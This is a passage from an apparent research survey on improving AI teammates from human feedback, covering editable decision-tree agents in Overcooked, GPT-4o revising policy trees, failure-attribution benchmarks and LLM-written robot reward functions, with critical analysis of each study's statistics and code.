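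In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly. The editing group's scores fell after the first round and then started to recover. In the last two rounds, several of its members beat the best score in the network group. Paleja and colleagues connect the fall and recovery with Bruce Tuckman's 1965 model, in which human teams often get worse while their members sort out their roles. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that some of the first edits were bad and participants later corrected them.

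The visible-tree group could read the agent's rules, but this alone made no measurable difference to its performance compared with the hidden-tree group. The trees had only two or three leaves, so there was little to read, and the result is weak evidence about explanations of more complicated agents, such as the one in the Minecraft tool.

Participants disagreed sharply about the editing screen's usability. Their scores averaged 58.25 ± 27.61, with some above 75 and others below 35. In Optional Collaboration, people familiar with decision trees improved more over the rounds and scored higher in the last one. Experience with video games had no significant effect. The analysis of the last round covered all five groups, including two that never saw a tree, so familiarity with trees may partly reflect a general technical background. Most participants were engineering students, and other people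 might find the screen even harder to use. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people use ordinary language to describe the changes they want.

People's opinions of the agents did not always match the scores. In Optional Collaboration, participants rated teamwork as more fluent with the tree they could edit than with the retrained tree or the hidden one. Their ratings of the edited tree and the network did not differ significantly in either kitchen, although the network scored much higher in Forced Coordination.

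### The tree agents started behind

The network's lead is hard to interpret because the network already played better before any participant played with it. The table shows the trained agents' average scores over 50 simulated games with their training partners, along with the two scripts.

| Agent or script | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision tree | 315.22 ± 14.59 | 171.46 ± 18.89 |
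| Neural network | 403.16 ± 16.08 | 295.02 ± 1.86 |
| Script: each cook works alone | – | 306 |
| Script: cooks share ingredients | – | 408 |

The tree's score was 78% of the network's in Forced Coordination and 58% in Optional Collaboration. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge this confound and call for better ways to train readable agents.

The agents' practice partners differed too. The network practised with 96 partners, while the tree practised with one partner that was learning at the same time. Two agents that learn together can develop habits that work only with each other. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of agents this way in a different version of Overcooked. The agents succeeded in every game with their training partner but in only 18.75% of games with unfamiliar partners. The tree agents may therefore have been even worse with people than their training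 scores suggest, for reasons unrelated to their being trees.

All four tree groups started with the same agent, so the confound does not affect comparisons among them. But a poor agent is easier to improve than a good one. A participant might fix an obvious mistake in a tree that scores 171 but not know how to improve one that scores 300. The editing group made its clear gains in the kitchen where the tree started further behind, which fits this explanation, though two kitchens are too few to establish a pattern.

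The experiment also kept its neural network fixed between rounds and used a tree in the retraining group, so the results cannot show whether retraining a black-box agent on a person's play would help.

Developers now also have stronger networks to start from. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens. They then had 73 people play 200-step games with it and with five other agents, including one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. The new agent had the highest average score in both test kitchens, although it had never practised in either and most of the others had. Someone who edits a tree today would have to match a better network than the one in the 2024 study.

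### A clone made from a few rounds

By the start of the last round in a kitchen, the software had at most 600 time steps of the participant's play there. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which used 2,400 steps for a single game, reports that many earlier Overcooked studies used 400 or 600. The software built the clone by adjusting an existing model of human play. But 600 steps can contain only a few examples of any particular situation, and where there are none, the clone's prediction rests on the existing model or is a guess.

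People change how they play in response to the agent, so a longer record would not solve every problem. In an experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people played Overcooked repeatedly with a trained agent and gradually delivered a larger share of the soups. A clone trained on someone's first few games would have underestimated the share they delivered later.

The design of the retraining group made such changes likely. Suppose the agent never fetches dishes, so the participant fetches them all. The clone does the same, and the retrained agent learns to leave dishes alone. Before the next round, the participant looks at the tree, decides this is unfair and plans to leave the dishes to the agent. Neither cook then fetches a dish, so the soup stays in the pot. The clone was accurate when the software made it, but out of date by the time the person played with the agent again.

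Biswas and colleagues deal with this by training an agent with simulated partners that adapt to it. In their game, two cooks have to make one of three salads without talking, and each can reach only some of the ingredients, so they succeed only if they settle on the same salad. The training has three levels:

- At level 0, the researchers write simple partners that follow a fixed plan.
- At level 1, they train partners to work with the level-0 partners. Because a level-1 partner does not know in advance which salad the other cook will make, it has to watch and adjust.
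- At level 2, they train the final agent with the level-1 partners, which no longer learn but still respond to whatever the agent does.

The level-1 partners learned to wait, choosing a salad after the other cook in 85.5% of games. The final agent learned to choose first, and did so in 79.6% of games with level-1 partners it had not played with before. Otherwise, two cautious cooks can each wait for the other until time runs out.

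The agent succeeded in 82% of games with these unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 63% for the same type of agent trained only with fixed partners. Five other types of agent also did better after the three-level training, and one rose from 35% to 92%, so the benefit does not depend on one design. In a harder version, where partners could make only some of the salads, the agent often picked up an ingredient and held it, then used the partner's reaction to work out which salads the partner could make.

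The results with people are encouraging but less extensive. In a study with 25 participants, teams delivered the salad in 79.6% of games with the new agent and in 52.0% with an agent trained by an earlier method, PACE. The success rate with the new agent rose over each set of five games, while the rate with PACE stayed about the same. The simulated partners were all made by the same process, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt in other ways, including irrational ones. They also cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every adaptive partner.

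The agent finished training before it played with the participants, then adjusted to them during play. *CooT* (2025) describes another agent that adapts during play. After eight consecutive rounds with each agent, 18 of 36 people chose it as their favourite. Neither study revised an agent from a record of one person's earlier play. To do that with an adaptive partner model, a developer would need examples of how the person's play changed when the agent's play changed. The retraining group produced at most three such examples per person in each kitchen, and none if the software kept the old tree each time.

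### Judging whether an update helped

In the editing group, only the participant judged whether an edit had improved the agent. They had to decide from a single 200-step round, even though the agent chose its errands partly at random and they were still learning the game.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well people make this kind of judgement. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. Participants watched an agent move around a grid, where it gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants marked the moves they disagreed with and gave the moves they would have made. The software then chose, from a set of already trained agents, the one that best matched their corrections. This happened five times.

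The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse. One group received every update automatically. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and decided which to keep. Some compared the agents on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

When people received every update automatically, 74% of the updates improved the agent's score on the board the person had corrected, but only 65% improved its average over 18 boards. So at least 9% of the updates fixed the problem the person had seen without making the agent better overall.

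People who compared the agents on the corrected board rejected updates that did not help overall only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the board with the largest difference. This may be because the new agent really did do better on the board they saw. When an update did improve play on the corrected board, they recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the group that saw the largest difference.

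Better judgements led to better agents. People who saw the largest difference ended up with agents that averaged 9.77 over the 18 boards, compared with 8.11 for people who received every update. But they were less likely than people who saw the corrected board to say that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. A designer who chose a demonstration based on people's satisfaction might therefore choose the one that makes them worse at spotting a harmful update.

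The experiment was simpler than a real revision would be, because Solomon and colleagues gave everyone the same scoring rules and could use them to find the most revealing board. When an agent is supposed to suit one person's preferences, nobody has an exact formula for the score. A developer could instead look for situations where the old and new agents choose different actions. This would be easy for the trees in the Overcooked experiment, because 13 yes-or-no features have only 8,192 possible combinations, all of which a computer could check. The editing screen could then show the participant a few kitchens where the edit changes the agent's action, including some that had not come up in the last round.

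## A language model that revises a decision tree from records of play

In the Overcooked experiment, people who wanted a better agent had to edit its decision tree by hand. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to edit the tree. In the paper's method, Co-π-tree, GPT-4o first writes a decision tree for Overcooked-AI. Software then uses the tree to play with a partner, and GPT-4o reads a record of the play and rewrites part of the tree. The loop runs ten times.

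This is close to what Gu and colleagues proposed for white-box agents, except that the records came from games with simulated partners instead of people, and there was no debrief transcript. GPT-4o had to find the faults in the record without a person's complaints to guide it.

### How GPT-4o writes the tree

The tree works from a short description of the kitchen, which lists what each cook is holding, what each cook did last, how many onions are in each pot, whether a soup is ready, and whether any pot has room. The description leaves out the cooks' positions. As in the earlier experiment, the agent chooses an errand and a separate program, the executor, works out the steps. This agent has six errands to choose from.

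GPT-4o writes two trees. The partner-prediction tree guesses which errand the partner is on. For example, if the partner has just picked up an onion and is still holding it, the tree predicts that the partner will put it in a pot. The action tree then chooses the agent's own errand and can use the prediction as one of its conditions:

$$\hat{z}_t = T^{\text{pred}}(x_t), \qquad a_t = T^{\text{act}}(x_t, \hat{z}_t)$$

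Here $x_t$ is the description of the kitchen at step *t*, $\hat{z}_t$ is the partner's predicted errand and $a_t$ is the agent's errand.

GPT-4o then translates both trees into a single Python function made of "if" rules. If the code crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again. Once the code works, the agent plays without a language model. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it took 97.1% less time per decision than the average of two agents that consult a language model during play.

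### From a game to an edit

The executor runs the tree in 400-step games with a simulated partner and writes a trace, a log of play that is partly in words. Each entry describes the scene and records which errand the tree chose, whether the agent could carry it out and what the partner did, so the trace shows when the agent misjudged its partner.

GPT-4o reads the trace, the tree and the score, then writes a short reflection. It is instructed to identify the one recurring inefficiency that does the most damage and the branch that causes it. The reflection must describe what the branch does now, what it should do instead and which rules must stay the same. GPT-4o then writes a new version of the tree with that change.

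The instructions also tell GPT-4o not to answer "no change" unless the game was almost perfectly efficient. This keeps the revisions going, but GPT-4o will usually name a fault even when the tree is good and the partner was to blame.

The new tree replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well:

$$S_{\text{new}} \geq S_{\text{best}}$$

Otherwise the software goes back to the best tree so far, and GPT-4o writes a new reflection on it. Each time a new tree fails to beat the best score, the software also raises GPT-4o's temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied, so that it tries bolder edits. The temperature starts at 0.4 and can reach 1.2.

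### The premature dish

Zhang and colleagues publish one repair in full. The agent played in Cramped Room, a small kitchen with one pot, and its partner was a model trained to imitate recorded human play. The first tree averaged 160.0 points a game, or eight soups.

According to GPT-4o's reflections, the agent was too quick to fetch dishes. If its hands were empty and a soup was ready, it went for a dish even when a pot still had room for onions. Three edits made it into the final tree:

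- When a soup is ready and the agent's hands are empty, fetch a dish only if no pot has room. Otherwise, fetch an onion.
- When the agent is holding a dish and no soup is ready, put the dish down if a pot is cooking. If all the pots are idle, fetch an onion.
- When the partner's hands are empty, a soup is ready and no pot has room, predict that the partner will fetch a dish. The old tree predicted an onion.

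The score rose to 186.7, a little over nine soups a game, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the three edits combined. The tree is readable, so anyone can check this explanation against the rules, and part of it looks doubtful.

Cramped Room has only one pot, and a pot holding a finished soup is full, so a soup should never be ready while a pot has room. The first edit may help in kitchens with two pots, but it is very unlikely to have raised the score in this one.

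The second edit contains a mistake, because a cook can hold only one thing and so an agent holding a dish cannot pick up an onion. The instructions for writing reflections include this as an example of what GPT-4o must never propose. The mistake may have done no harm, because GPT-4o could add a check for impossible tasks when it translated the tree into Python.

The remaining possible explanations are the rest of the second edit, the better prediction, other differences between the two trees, and luck. Zhang and colleagues do not report a separate score for each edit. Having the old tree play with one edit at a time would show which edits mattered.

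### What the revisions added

Zhang and colleagues tested the whole method with six simulated partners: the clone of human play and five neural networks trained in different ways. They revised each tree using games with one partner, then tested it with the others. They also tested trees that GPT-4o had written but never revised.

The table gives average scores for the first of the two player positions. Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents from earlier work, and CausalPlan, which uses a language model during play, had the highest average among them.

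| Kitchen | Tree without revision | Tree with revision | CausalPlan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 163.1 | 182.3 | 174.5 |
| Coordination Ring | 153.8 | 165.9 | 155.7 |
| Counter Circuit | 104.0 | 117.8 | 108.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 260.3 | 274.6 | 250.4 |
| Forced Coordination | 66.8 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Revision helped in four kitchens, in both positions. In Forced Coordination, the revised tree scored about four points lower in the first position and almost the same in the second (35.6 against 35.8).

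Zhang and colleagues report that Co-π-tree scored 35.4% above "the baseline average", which covers all eight earlier agents, including some weak ones. Across the five kitchens and both positions, Co-π-tree averaged 153.6 points, while the eight agents together averaged 113.5. The best rival, CausalPlan, averaged 144.4, so Co-π-tree led it by 6.4%.

The tree without revision averaged 142.1, 25% above the eight agents and just below CausalPlan. Most of the 35.4% gain therefore came from GPT-4o's first attempt, which it based on the rules of the game and a few example scenes. Reading the records and revising the tree added about 8%, enough to move Co-π-tree past CausalPlan.

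### The study with people

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 20 volunteers aged 18 to 30 from a local university. Nearly all were new to Overcooked, so each played at least five practice rounds. They then played two games with each agent, one in each position. They did not know what order the agents would come in.

The study compared the full method with two reduced versions. In one, GPT-4o wrote a prediction tree, but the action tree did not use its predictions. The other had no prediction tree. The full method had the highest average score in all five kitchens, although not every difference was statistically significant.

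This is good evidence that an agent works better with people when it takes account of what they are about to do. It does not show whether revision helps, because all three versions had gone through the same ten rounds and the volunteers did not play with an unrevised tree. The software also made no revisions based on the volunteers' games.

Testing revisions on simulated partners can mislead developers. With those partners, the version that did not use its own predictions averaged 155.0 points, slightly more than the full version's 153.6. A developer who relied on these scores would have chosen the version that did worse with people.

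### One partner's habits

Zhang and colleagues think the trees did poorly in Forced Coordination because they fitted one partner's habits. In that kitchen, one cook can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots. If the partner used for revision always leaves a dish on the counter as soon as the soup starts cooking, GPT-4o may write a tree that waits for the dish. With a partner who brings onions first, every errand the agent chooses is still allowed, but the two cooks spend much of the game waiting.

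The trees depended less on the kitchen they had learned in. When Zhang and colleagues used trees that had learned in one kitchen in a second kitchen, without changing them, several did about as well as trees that had learned in the second. The results were again weaker in Forced Coordination.

Fitting one partner is part of the purpose when an agent will play with the same person again, though it is a fault when the agent will play with strangers. But some of what a person does in one session is a response to the old agent, as with the clones in the Overcooked experiment, so a tree fitted to that session can be out of date by the next game.

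A developer can reduce the risk by testing each revision with several partners. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for a competitive game in which two round robots try to push each other out of a ring. A language model writes the robot's policy as a Python program. After some matches, the model reads the logs, lists the program's flaws and suggests repairs, and then another call to the model rewrites the code. Programs written this way did better than those rewritten directly from the raw logs, so the separate diagnosis seems worthwhile.

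A new program joins the pool of accepted programs only after it wins 60% of its matches against those already there, and it faces the stronger ones more often. After 20 improvements, the latest program won all its matches against four simpler ones, three of which a language model had also written. Testing against a pool gives a protection that Co-π-tree lacks, because a program that has learned to exploit one opponent's weakness will probably fail against the others. But Lv and colleagues did not test their programs with people, and they leave cooperative games to future work.

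In a kitchen, the equivalent would be a pool of partners with different habits. For a returning player, the pool could include clones made from several of that person's sessions, so that a tree that suits only the latest session does not pass.

### Luck in the acceptance test

The rule for accepting a new tree compares two scores, and both depend partly on luck. The same tree with the same partner may deliver eight soups in one game and ten in the next.

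As an illustration, suppose that a tree's scores have a standard deviation of 18 points from game to game, and that each tree plays five games. The standard error of the difference between two trees' averages is then

$$18 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 11.4$$

Two equally good trees will often score 10 points or more apart. A new tree that is truly 10 points better than the old one will still score lower about 19% of the time, and the software will then reject it. The software will accept a tree that is 10 points worse equally often.

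Trying many trees makes this worse, because the software keeps the luckiest result. If GPT-4o wrote ten equally good trees, the highest of their ten averages would be about 12 points too high. The rule then compares later trees with that inflated score without requiring the old tree to play again, so a better tree with ordinary luck may fall short.

Zhang and colleagues do not state how many games each acceptance test includes. The repaired tree's average of 186.7 points is consistent with 28 soups over three games. It can't be an average over five games, because each soup is worth 20 points and a five-game average would be a multiple of four. If both trees played three games, the repaired tree's improvement over 160.0 comes from four more soups. Assuming the same standard deviation of 18 for both trees, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so the gain of 26.7 is less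 than two standard errors.

The comparison across kitchens is stronger evidence that revision helps, because it uses new games with other partners and shows gains in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and position. The main doubt is whether any particular edit should have been accepted.

Playing 72 games with each tree would reduce the standard error in the illustration to 3 points. A developer can easily run that many games with simulated partners, but not with a person, who may play only two or three in an evening. The developer should also test the old tree again alongside the new one, and score the winner again on fresh games before reporting how much it improved.

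A fixed pass mark has the same weakness. If PolicyEvolve's 60% test used ten matches, as its published win rates do, a program exactly as good as its opponents would win at least six 38% of the time, assuming no draws. Since the language model can keep rewriting a program until it passes, some programs that are no better than their opponents will pass.

### Finding the decision to blame

GPT-4o can repair the right branch only if it first works out which one lost the points. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often it identified the right one. Other researchers have measured how well language models identify the cause of a failure in a different setting, using logs of AI agents that failed at a task they worked on together, such as finding an answer on the web.

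Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 such failures in a benchmark called Who&When. They looked for each failure's decisive error, which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best accuracy from a language model was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

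Newer models do much better but still miss about half of the decisive errors in short logs and more in long ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several recent models on part of the benchmark. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tested both GPT-4o, which Co-π-tree uses, and their own method, SOAP. The table shows how often each found the exact step.

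| Model or method | Short logs (about nine steps) | Longer logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| SOAP, using a small open model | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The two papers used small, different samples of the logs. The 39.3% for Opus 4.8, for example, fits 11 correct answers out of 28. The differences among the newer models therefore mean little, but the gap between them and GPT-4o is large.

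The task is hard partly because the consequences of a mistake are often easier to see than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a log in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its failed attempts to recover in later steps look worse than the click. SOAP gives every step a suspicion score based on the internal activity of a language model that reads the log. It then raises the scores of earlier steps if suspicious later steps depend on them.

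The same problem arises when the agent picks up a dish too early. The waste becomes obvious later, when the agent waits by the pot with an empty dish. An editor that tries to fix the waiting may write a rule about where to stand, which won't stop the agent from fetching dishes too early.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes logs from a household game, which resemble Overcooked more closely than web searches do. When seven models read these logs directly, they found the decisive step in only 9% to 19% of cases, and the researchers' own method found it in 26%. In a sample of 50 failures from several kinds of task, the agents made an average of 7.6 mistakes per failure. They later repaired 62% of the mistakes that were not decisive, so a model that just looks for something wrong will find many errors that did not matter.

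Even so, agents' success rate rose by 10.8% on average when they received a diagnosis before trying the same task again. A diagnosis can describe the problem well enough to help even if it misses the exact step.

GPT-4o's task in Co-π-tree may also be easier than these percentages indicate. It has to name a branch, and a bad branch can cause the same mistake many times in 400 steps, which gives GPT-4o many chances to detect it. The task is harder in other ways, because a game of Overcooked ends with a score that could have been higher rather than a single failure to trace back, and the partner causes some of the lost time.

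What the log contains also matters. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model either a full record or one without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. The model found the decisive step in about 30% of the full records and 17% of the reduced ones. When it could also rerun the system from a suspect step to test its theory, accuracy rose to about 33%. Co-π-tree's trace includes what the agent knew at each decision, and its simulated partners would make reruns easy, though the method does not use reruns to check a reflection.

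Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. If one agent makes a mistake and another was supposed to check for it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, whereas Who&When uses the earliest decisive mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows more than one reasonable answer. When two cooks both arrive at the pot with a dish, an editor could reasonably blame either, so it needs the player's complaint to choose.

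### Turning a complaint into a test

*Human-in-the-Loop Agent Development for Catan*, a hobby project by a developer who writes as vsanimator, shows a simple way to use such complaints. In the board game Catan, players trade resources and build roads and settlements. The developer played against agents based on the language model GPT-5.2 and won all of the first few games. The agents built roads that led nowhere and accepted terrible trades.

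When an agent made a bad move, the developer could save the position as a "drill". A drill contains the full game state, the agent's move, the move it should have made and, optionally, the reason. The first batch had about 60 drills.

The software sorted similar drills into groups, usually of two to four, and a language model wrote ten possible guidelines for each group. The software then put the agent back into the saved positions with each guideline and kept the guideline that produced the most correct moves. During a game, the agent received the guideline whose drills most resembled the current position.

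The developer then won three of five games and, after another round of drills, two of four. vsanimator acknowledges that these numbers are very small, and the developer may also have played differently from one batch to the next. The software also tested the guidelines on the same positions the language model had used to write them, so a guideline could pass by fitting those few positions and be useless elsewhere. Holding back one or two drills from each group for testing would have helped to catch this.

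Saved positions would suit a decision tree even better. Given the same description of the kitchen, Co-π-tree's Python function always chooses the same errand, so luck cannot affect the result. For the complaint that both cooks keep fetching dishes, a developer could save this position:

- **Kitchen:** a soup is ready, the partner is holding a dish and the agent's hands are empty.
- **What the agent did:** fetched a dish.
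- **What the person wanted:** fetch an onion.

In a second position, the partner is holding an onion and the agent should still fetch a dish. Without this position, a tree that never fetches dishes would pass. The developer could also rerun both positions after every edit to see whether the edit had undone the repair.

One of the example scenes in Zhang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o shows almost the same kitchen. A soup is ready, no pot has room, the partner is holding a dish and the agent has nothing. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the agent fetch a dish anyway, in case the partner is slow or has other plans. That may be sensible with an unreliable simulated partner, but it is the behavior the person complained about. A developer who adds the complaint as a test would also have to change the example, or GPT-4o would receive contradictory instructions every time it rewrote the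 tree.

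## Reward functions written by a language model from people's comments

GPT-4o could repair the Overcooked cook because the cook's rules were readable. When the agent is a neural network, a language model has to revise its reward function instead. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) and *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describe systems that do this for simulated robots. Both used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

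Both use the same loop. GPT-4 writes a reward function as a short program, and reinforcement learning trains a policy with it. A person watches a video of the trained robot and comments on it, and GPT-4 then rewrites the program.

### Eureka without a person

Most of Eureka's results come from a version of the loop in which software takes the person's place. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward can measure, such as the robot's speed and the positions of its joints. It writes 16 reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one that executes without errors. The software then scores the policies with a fitness function, a fixed formula that measures success at the task. For a humanoid robot that has to run, the formula is its forward speed.

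The software also writes a summary of how each part of the best reward changed during training. In one example, the part for an object's position changed as the robot learned, but the part for its rotation stayed near 2.2 throughout. GPT-4 concluded that the robot was not learning to rotate the object and rescaled that part. It uses each summary to write 16 new versions of the best reward, and the search runs for five rounds. Its aim is

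$$\max_R F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

where $R$ is the reward code, $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm produces with it and $F$ is the fitness function.

Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each of 29 tasks, which together involved ten kinds of robot. GPT-4's rewards did better than rewards written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the training summaries, the average result on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

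So GPT-4 could write good rewards when it had a formula for measuring success and many attempts. These results are little evidence of how well it can write rewards from people's comments, because nobody gave any.

### Four comments on a running robot

In the version with human feedback, Ma and colleagues replaced the training summary with a person's typed comments. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and the task was to make the humanoid run as fast as possible.

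GPT-4's first reward function mainly rewarded forward speed, and the robot learned to travel in squat jumps. The person described the jumping and asked for a reward that would produce running. The two simplified programs below show what GPT-4 changed, with plain names for the quantities.

Before the comment:

```
reward = forward_speed - energy_cost - joint_limit_cost
if fallen: reward = fall_penalty
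```

After the comment:

```
reward = forward_speed - energy_cost - joint_limit_cost
reward += abs(joint_a - joint_b)   # alternate the legs
reward -= feet_off_ground          # do not jump
reward += uprightness              # keep the torso up
if fallen: reward = fall_penalty
```

The published code has two faults, though the new lines look sensible. The line about alternating legs rewards a difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot that always keeps one leg in front can get the bonus. GPT-4 also had to guess which joints to use, because the simulator code it received did not name them. The line about jumping sums a count across all the robots training in parallel and subtracts the total from every robot's reward, so a robot that jumps loses exactly as much as one that does not.

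With the new reward, the robot learned a low "duck walk". After a comment about this, GPT-4 increased the reward for an upright torso and added a penalty for a low one. The robot then learned to hop on one foot. The two faulty lines may have contributed to the hopping, since GPT-4 kept both in every later version.

When the person complained about the hopping, GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally but dropped the penalty for a low torso and a bonus for height. In the fourth comment, the person asked for the torso penalty back. GPT-4 restored it but not the height bonus.

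The fourth comment was about the program, not the robot's movement. Someone who saw only videos would have had to wait for another round of training to see whether the duck walk returned. The commenter caught the missing penalty sooner by reading the code, but didn't catch the two faulty lines, which take some programming knowledge to spot.

Ma and colleagues then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had not worked on the research. One showed the robot trained with the comments, and the other showed the robot trained with the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with the comments, although it ran a little slower. The automatic search would have rejected this robot because the search's fitness function measured only speed.

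This is a success for the method, but the evidence is one pair of videos. The comparison also favored the comments, because the automatic search was never asked for a natural way of running. If Ma and colleagues had added that request to the original task description and the search had produced an equally popular robot, the back-and-forth would have been unnecessary.

### Comments on a robot that would not let go

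Xie and colleagues give GPT-4 a short, hand-written summary of the simulator instead of its source code. In one version, they also give it an expert's reward for a different task as an example. The rewards GPT-4 wrote without any comments from people did about as well as the experts' or better on 13 of 17 tasks, most of them for a robot arm. Two simpler robots trained with its rewards also learned six new movements, such as a backflip, with success rates of 94% to 100%.

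The researchers tried human comments on two more problems. They wrote the comments themselves but looked only at videos and a graph of the training results, as an ordinary user would.

In the harder problem, a robot arm had to stack one cube on another and let go. With the first reward function in the published example, the arm stacked the cube but kept holding it. A person commented that it should release the cube after stacking it. The table shows roughly how many points the robot received per time step under the reward function before and after this comment.

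| What the robot does | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Holds the cube still on top of the other | 3 | 5 |
| Has let go, and the cube stays in place | 5 | 10 |

The first reward function already gave the robot more points for letting go of the cube than for holding it. But the robot lost the points for holding as soon as it opened its gripper, and received the points for letting go only once the cube was still. It may rarely have reached that stage in training. The revision raised the difference between the two rewards from 2 points to 5.

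The revision also contained a mistake. One line was supposed to give the robot 3 points for letting go of the cube, but it runs only while the robot is holding the cube, so the robot can never get those points. The line still had some effect, because it also subtracts 3 points for holding on.

After this revision, the robot succeeded only some of the time. In the next comment, the person asked for a "denser" reward, one that gives credit for more of the small steps towards the goal. Xie and colleagues want people without technical knowledge to be able to use the method, but few such people would think to ask for a denser reward.

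People gave two rounds of comments on each of several of GPT-4's first attempts at a reward function. When GPT-4 had started from an expert's example, the success rate rose from zero to almost 100%, but the comments helped less when it had started without one. Comments can therefore repair a reward function that is nearly right, but they may not fix a poor one.

The other problem was with a four-legged robot called Ant. GPT-4 wrote a reward function for lying down, but the robot learned to lie the wrong way up. One comment about which way its body should face corrected this.

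### Teaching the model that writes the code

In a larger study, *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), non-experts from outside the research team taught 78 tasks to five kinds of robot by typing messages next to a simulation. Google's language model PaLM 2 answered each message with 10 to 15 lines of reward code on average.

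The robot could act on the new code at once, because a planning program used the simulator to work out the movements that would earn the most reward, without training a network. The median exchange took 56 seconds, and the person spent most of that time watching the robot. The person marked each session as a success or a failure when it ended. Successful sessions took two or three messages on average, while failed ones took five or six.

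Liang and colleagues then used the recorded sessions to train PaLM 2 itself. They treated each session as a sequence

$$[P, h_0, c_0, h_1, c_1, \ldots, h_T, c_T, r]$$

where $P$ is the standard prompt, $h_t$ is a message from the person, $c_t$ is the code the model wrote in reply and $r$ is the person's verdict. The model learned to continue an unfinished session, so it learned to predict people's next comments as well as to write code. In use, it generates several possible continuations, looks for a short one that ends in success and sends the robot the next piece of code from it.

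With the trained model, people's success rate on tasks outside the training data rose by 26.9%, and the average number of corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9. For robots and commands the model had not been trained on, the success rate rose by 31.5%. Liang and colleagues also checked whether people had simply become better teachers, but their user studies suggested that the model was the more likely cause of the improvement.

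Revising a reward changes one robot's behaviour at one task, but training PaLM 2, the model that writes the rewards, means one person's corrections can help someone else with a different task. Liang and colleagues labelled the best teachers' sessions "top-user" and then had the model treat everyone as a top user. This step alone improved success on unseen tasks by 10.5%, although the top users had taught only 14% of the tasks.

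This approach needs many sessions, and it does not by itself adapt a robot to the person who complained. Someone who wants a robot to move more gently still has to say so, but the trained model should need fewer attempts to get it right.

### Later searches that use human feedback

Much of the work that followed Eureka improves the automatic search. *ROOT* (2026), which looks for rewards that produce user-specified behaviours, lists several examples, including RF-Agent, which organises the search as a tree. It also lists REvolve, which still evolves reward functions but uses human feedback to guide the evolution.

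In Eureka's experiment with comments, GPT-4 wrote only one reward function per round, so the person could ask for changes but had no alternatives to choose from. REvolve addresses this weakness with a search that keeps many candidates, which can recover from one bad revision, such as one that drops a penalty.

But people then have more videos to judge. Eureka's automatic search trains up to 80 policies, and comparing every pair would take 3,160 judgements. A practical method has to request only selected comparisons, or use software to discard the obvious failures before a person sees them.

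### When one comment fits several rewards

A comment rarely determines a single reward function. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot told to open a cabinet. It could satisfy the instruction by pulling the handle or by prying at the edge of the door, but prying might damage the cabinet.

The Overcooked complaint about duplicate dishes is ambiguous too. A language model might write the 5-point penalty described earlier, for picking up a dish while the partner is holding one, or it might subtract 5 points whenever the agent picks up any dish. Both penalties discourage duplicate dishes.

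The table scores three invented clips, in each of which the team delivers one 20-point soup.

| What happens in the clip | Penalty for a duplicate dish | Penalty for any dish |
|---|---:|---:|
| The player has a dish and the agent fetches an onion | 20 | 20 |
| The player has a dish and the agent fetches another | 15 | 15 |
| The player is busy with onions and the agent fetches the dish | 20 | 15 |

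The player would probably prefer the third clip to the second. The penalty for a duplicate dish also ranks the third clip higher, but the penalty for any dish gives both clips the same score. A developer could discover this difference before training anything by asking the player one question.

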